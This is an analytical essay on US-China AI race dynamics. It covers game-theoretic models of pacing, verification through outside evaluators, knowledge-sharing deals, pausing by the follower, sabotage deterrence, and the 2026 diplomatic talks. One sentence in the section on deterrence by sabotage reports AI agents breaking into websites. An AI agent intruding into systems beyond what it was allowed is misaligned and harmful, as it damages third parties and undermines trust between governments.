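If racing makes developers careless, they could agree to pacing, which means deliberately slowing capability development so that safety work can keep up. Leaders have reason to distrust such an agreement because a rival could catch up and then break it, and followers because it could keep them in second place for good. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that fear of being "permanently left behind" would make any arms-control agreement extremely unstable in a tight race. From the trailing side, China's president, Xi Jinping, warned in July 2026 that unequal access to technology could create "new historical injustices", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

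Many people conclude that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher that also quotes Aschenbrenner, shows that this depends on the chance of disaster. Suppose winning is worth $W$, losing costs $W$, and a disaster costs both sides $D$. If one side builds powerful AI while the other holds back, it wins unless the AI causes a disaster, which happens with probability $p$. Holding back is then better for both as long as

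$$p > \frac{W}{W+D}.$$

If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is a 10% chance of disaster. Above that, neither side wants to build if it expects the other to hold back, but each still wants to build if it expects the other to build. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Each side needs to be sure the other will hold back, but they don't need penalties to keep the agreement.

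A lead doesn't change that threshold, but it can make an agreement pointless for the leader when the risk of disaster is low. With an 80% chance of winning and the same costs, the leader prefers an open race to mutual restraint if the risk is below about 6%, while the follower still prefers mutual restraint. A leader who thinks disaster is unlikely may therefore reject a deal that the follower would accept.

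### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

In the essay, each side chooses once between building and holding back. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two AI firms can change speed at any time and respond to each other. Each firm develops at a speed between 0 and 1. Safety research raises a capability threshold at a constant speed $g$, and there is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below it. Once that firm is above the threshold, a disaster that ends both firms' profits can happen at any moment, and the risk may grow as the firm gets further above it. Pausing above the threshold doesn't remove the danger immediately, because existing models stay unsafe until safety research catches up.

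In what the paper calls the pacing equilibrium, the follower races until it catches up. The leader expects this and chooses whether to stop immediately or race a little further first. If safety is too far behind, the leader never stops. Once the firms are level and close enough to the threshold, they pause until the threshold reaches them and then advance with it. The leader gives up its lead so that its rival will slow down too.

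Whether firms will do this depends on the effective hazard, a constant rate of disaster that would make racing from the threshold worth as much as it is in the model. If $\alpha$ is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit and $\beta$ the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it, the two cutoffs are

$$(1-g)(\alpha-\beta) \qquad \text{and} \qquad (1-g)\alpha.$$

Pacing together is worthwhile only if the hazard is at least as high as the extra profit growth both firms would get from racing. A firm that slows down alone gives up more, because it loses the profit from its own progress while its rival's progress hurts it as much as before. Even a brief slowdown against a rival that always races is worthwhile only if the hazard exceeds this larger loss. With $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ and $g = 1/2$, the cutoffs are 0.5 for pacing together and 1.0 for slowing down alone.

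| Effective hazard | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|
| below 0.5 | firms race, and permanent pacing is impossible |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | either both firms always race or they pace |
| above 1.0 | pacing is possible, and universal racing is not |

In the middle range, the result depends on what each firm expects of the other. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with an effective hazard of 0.9, in which the leader is at the threshold and 0.1 ahead. The leader earns 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit if it races immediately, and 0.3396 if it waits for a rival that never stops racing. The same formulas give about 0.370 if it waits and the rival slows down after drawing level. Waiting would therefore lower the leader's earnings by 1.5% if the rival kept racing and raise them by 7% if the rival slowed down. The leader should wait if it thinks there is at least a 17% chance that the rival will slow down.

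A longer lead makes it less attractive for the leader to wait for the follower to catch up, because the leader gives up more and has to wait longer. If the lead in this example were 0.3 instead of 0.1, the leader would earn slightly more by continuing to race than by starting to wait immediately, even if the rival were certain to cooperate. A government that widens its lead so that it can slow down safely could therefore have less reason to let its rival catch up.

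The model has no fixed unit of time, but choosing one shows how much risk these firms tolerate. With a unit of two years, a racing firm's profit would grow about 2.7-fold a year if its rival stood still, and the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1.0 mean a 22% and a 39% chance of disaster per year. The cutoffs are this high partly because the firms count only their own lost profits. They would slow down at lower risks if they also cared about the harm to everyone else.

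Faster safety research lowers the cutoffs too, because firms that keep pace with it give up less growth. If $g$ were 0.9, pacing would become possible at a 5% annual risk, and universal racing would stop being an equilibrium above about 10%. But as long as safety research advances more slowly than the firms' top speed, racing remains an equilibrium at low enough risk.

### Hidden models and one-sided restraint

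These results assume that each firm can see the other's progress. When Fudenberg and Koh add a delay before rivals see a new model, a firm can race while appearing to hold back. By the time its rival responds, the firm has a lead that the rival cannot close.

Under the paper's formula, with a constant hazard of 0.9 and the same profit figures, pacing can survive a delay of about 15 months on the two-year scale. At a hazard of 0.6, it can survive only two months. When the risk is barely high enough to make pacing worthwhile, a little secrecy is enough to prevent it. Above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting an outside evaluator such as METR work inside each company and report on models before release. Two companies in one country could arrange this fairly easily, but China and the United States would each have to let people the other trusts into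 some of their most closely guarded projects.

A developer could also slow down without an agreement. In Gan's model of three competing laboratories, the period in which AI takes over AI research lasts 18 months if they race, or 69 months under a common rule. If only one laboratory adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down less than they would under the common rule, and risk also falls by less. These figures are illustrative, so the comparison between one-sided and common restraint matters more than the exact number of months. Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed, so in the model each laboratory still gains as much from speeding up as it did before.

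### Trading knowledge for restraint

A leader may be able to get a follower to stop competing by offering something in return. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022, preliminary draft) proposes that the leader offer knowledge. Its example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and get help with civilian nuclear technology.

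In the model, research produces ordinary AI advances, and one of them unexpectedly turns out to be transformative AI, which ends the race. Research can also cause accidents that hurt both sides. Under the deal, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over an older one, so the gap stays constant. If either side breaks the deal, both go back to racing. While the deal holds, the leader is sure to reach transformative AI first, and the laggard gets a growing stock of tested technology for free. Accidents also become rarer because only one side is doing research.

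A deal to slow down requires both sides to prefer it to a race. In one worked example, the stakes are high, and ordinary advances are valuable enough that even a distant laggard would keep racing. A laggard one discovery behind refuses the deal because it has a good chance of winning. When it is two discoveries behind, both sides accept. When it is three or more behind, the leader refuses because the laggard is too weak to be worth paying. A deal requires a moderate gap only under such conditions. If ordinary advances are worth little, a distant laggard gives up anyway, and if they are worth too much, no gap allows a deal. Nobody knows how many months correspond to one discovery in the model, so we can't use the result to judge whether today's gap is suitable.

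Higher stakes can make the deal easier to reach. When Stafford and Trager make losing less harmful in their example, the leader won't share, no matter how large or small its lead is, because it no longer fears a race enough.

Paying the laggard to slow down often works less well than sharing knowledge with it. If the leader pays all at once, the laggard can keep the money and resume racing. If the leader pays in instalments, it keeps pulling ahead until the laggard is no threat, and then it can stop paying. A laggard that foresees this won't accept the deal. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to restart the race if the leader cheats. Stafford and Trager find some cases where only payments work, and others where a deal holds even though the leader cannot see whether the laggard is doing secret research.

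The main objection is that knowledge shared for harmless purposes may help with dangerous ones. Stafford and Trager cite some studies of nuclear aid which found that countries receiving civilian assistance were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons, although one of them also found that joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty made a weapons programme less likely. The problem would probably be worse in AI, because the same general-purpose model can write business software and attack a network. A leader could share safety methods, or access to a finished model instead of the means to build one, but a follower might consider that too little. The bargain also formalises the follower's second place. Many countries without nuclear weapons objected to a permanent division between nuclear and non-nuclear states, and the treaty's drafters added the promises of civilian technology partly to win them over.

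### Pausing from behind

Under another proposal, the follower pauses first, without payment. A follower that expects to lose anyway may prefer to lose to a careful leader. A public pause would relieve the pressure on the leader, which could then spend more time on safety and still win. In Armstrong's corner-cutting model, for example, a leader with an enmity of 0.6 chooses complete safety when it is six months ahead, but only half that level of safety when it is three months ahead.

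The follower gives up its chance of winning in return for a lower risk of disaster. Let $w$ be its chance of winning if nothing goes wrong. Suppose its pause would lower the chance of disaster from $p$ to $p'$, and let $e$ again be enmity, the cost of losing compared with the cost of a disaster. Pausing is better if

$$w < \frac{(p-p')(1-e)}{(1-p)\,e}.$$

If a pause cuts the risk from 30% to 20% and enmity is 0.6, a follower with less than about a 10% chance of winning should pause. With enmity at 0.9, it should pause only if its chance is below 1.6%. Moonshot and Zhipu would also lose paying customers by pausing, which further weakens the case for it.

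The most serious objection is that the leader might use the extra time to move further ahead instead of making its AI safer. The follower could restart, but from further behind. A short pause might also achieve little if the safety problems take years to solve. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a follower that slows down makes restraint less attractive to the leader, because the leader then has to wait longer for it to catch up. The two arguments differ because the case for pausing from behind assumes that a single winner keeps its lead, whereas Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms keep earning profits and the leader lets its rival catch up.

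### Deterrence by sabotage

Threats might restrain countries that don't trust each other enough to make an agreement. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that the United States and China could deter each other from seizing a decisive lead by threatening to sabotage or destroy the data centres of a rival that tried. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

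*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Hunter Ash, a critic of AI treaties who objects to the nuclear comparison. He argues that a country can retaliate after a nuclear attack, but can't build its own AI in response once a rival's AI has won. Sabotage is meant to solve this problem by damaging the rival's project before it is finished. It could also suit a trailing country, which may be able to damage a data centre even if it can't build an equally good model.

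The threat of sabotage works only if the other side thinks it is likely enough to be caught in time. Suppose a government values keeping to an agreement at 40 and a successful breakout at 100, and a sabotaged attempt would leave it at −50. It will keep to the agreement if it thinks the chance of timely sabotage is above 40%. A secret or widely dispersed project could bring the chance below that.

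An equally serious danger is that a government attacks because it mistakes ordinary research for a breakout, or retaliates because it mistakes an accident for sabotage. After OpenAI's agents broke into websites, researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote that if AI agents got into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that it had not ordered an attack, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Deterrence by sabotage would make that assurance harder to give, because each side would already expect such attacks.

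### How large a lead is enough

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries, chiefly China, and that if they slow down more, developers linked to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. He therefore wants the largest possible lead. Fudenberg and Koh recount that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon supported the call for pacing, while critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect established companies.

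Amodei's limit is real, but a five-month lead doesn't necessarily allow a five-month pause. The catch-up equation gives different results for the two hypothetical followers compared earlier, though both start 6 points, or about five months, behind.

| Leader's new pace | Follower with 9 points a year of its own, learning rate 1 | Follower with 3 points a year of its own, learning rate 2 |
|---|---|---|
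| complete stop | draws level after 6 months | draws level after 10 months |
| half speed | draws level after 19 months | never draws level |

The second follower depends more on the leader, so it slows down when the leader does. If Chinese developers resemble that follower, the United States has more room to slow down than its lead in months suggests. But if the leader sped up to gain more room, such a follower would speed up too.

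Qian replies to Amodei that no lead may ever feel large enough. On a trip to Washington, Qian asked people who wanted a larger lead how large it should be, and nobody had a clear answer. American policy seems to assume that larger is always better. Qian thinks anxiety about losing to China is a bigger obstacle to slowing down than a shortage of capability, so "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of development.

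The missing number supports Qian's diagnosis, but caution about China may still be rational, since estimates of the gap differ by months and leave out unreleased models. A government that wanted to slow down could still set a target in advance. It might estimate how much time the safety work needs, add a margin for errors in measuring the gap, and commit to slowing down once independent tests showed a lead of that size. Raising the target each time developers reached it would be good evidence for Qian's view.

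The size of the lead also affects what China could gain from an agreement. If chip controls are making China fall further behind, its government may see a proposal to slow down as another way to keep it behind. In Stafford and Trager's model, a leader may also stop offering anything in return once the gap is large. A wider lead therefore gives the United States more room to slow down alone, but it could make a mutual agreement harder to reach.

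### The talks between China and the United States

The U.S. and Chinese governments have so far discussed how to manage dangerous incidents, not how to slow development. In September 2026, they agreed to hold what the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to set up a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. An investor told AFP, in the article published by The Straits Times, that the channel's value will depend partly on what counts as an incident and who answers the call.

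US President Donald Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Chinese state media quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). At the summit that day, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not let anyone stifle it.

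The clearest result was an agreement that a human should be involved in any major military operation that uses AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced it on 20 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He added that it would not affect the competition between the two countries and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. The agreement was probably easier to reach because neither side has to slow its research to comply.

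Trump said the same day that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), nobody had explained by 21 November what these would contain or when the two countries would negotiate them. Still, the announcement is a change for Trump, who had argued that regulation would help China. Before the summit, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him more freedom to hold such talks. Chan also said that an arms-control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". His point about Trump's confidence is some evidence against Qian, because it suggests that a lead can make a government more willing to talk, if not yet to slow down.

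The US and Chinese leaders expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Exchanging methods could make both sides' models safer, but neither government would learn how far the other's developers had got. To reduce the secrecy that undermines pacing, they would have to share test results for unreleased models, and each country would then reveal how far ahead or behind it was.
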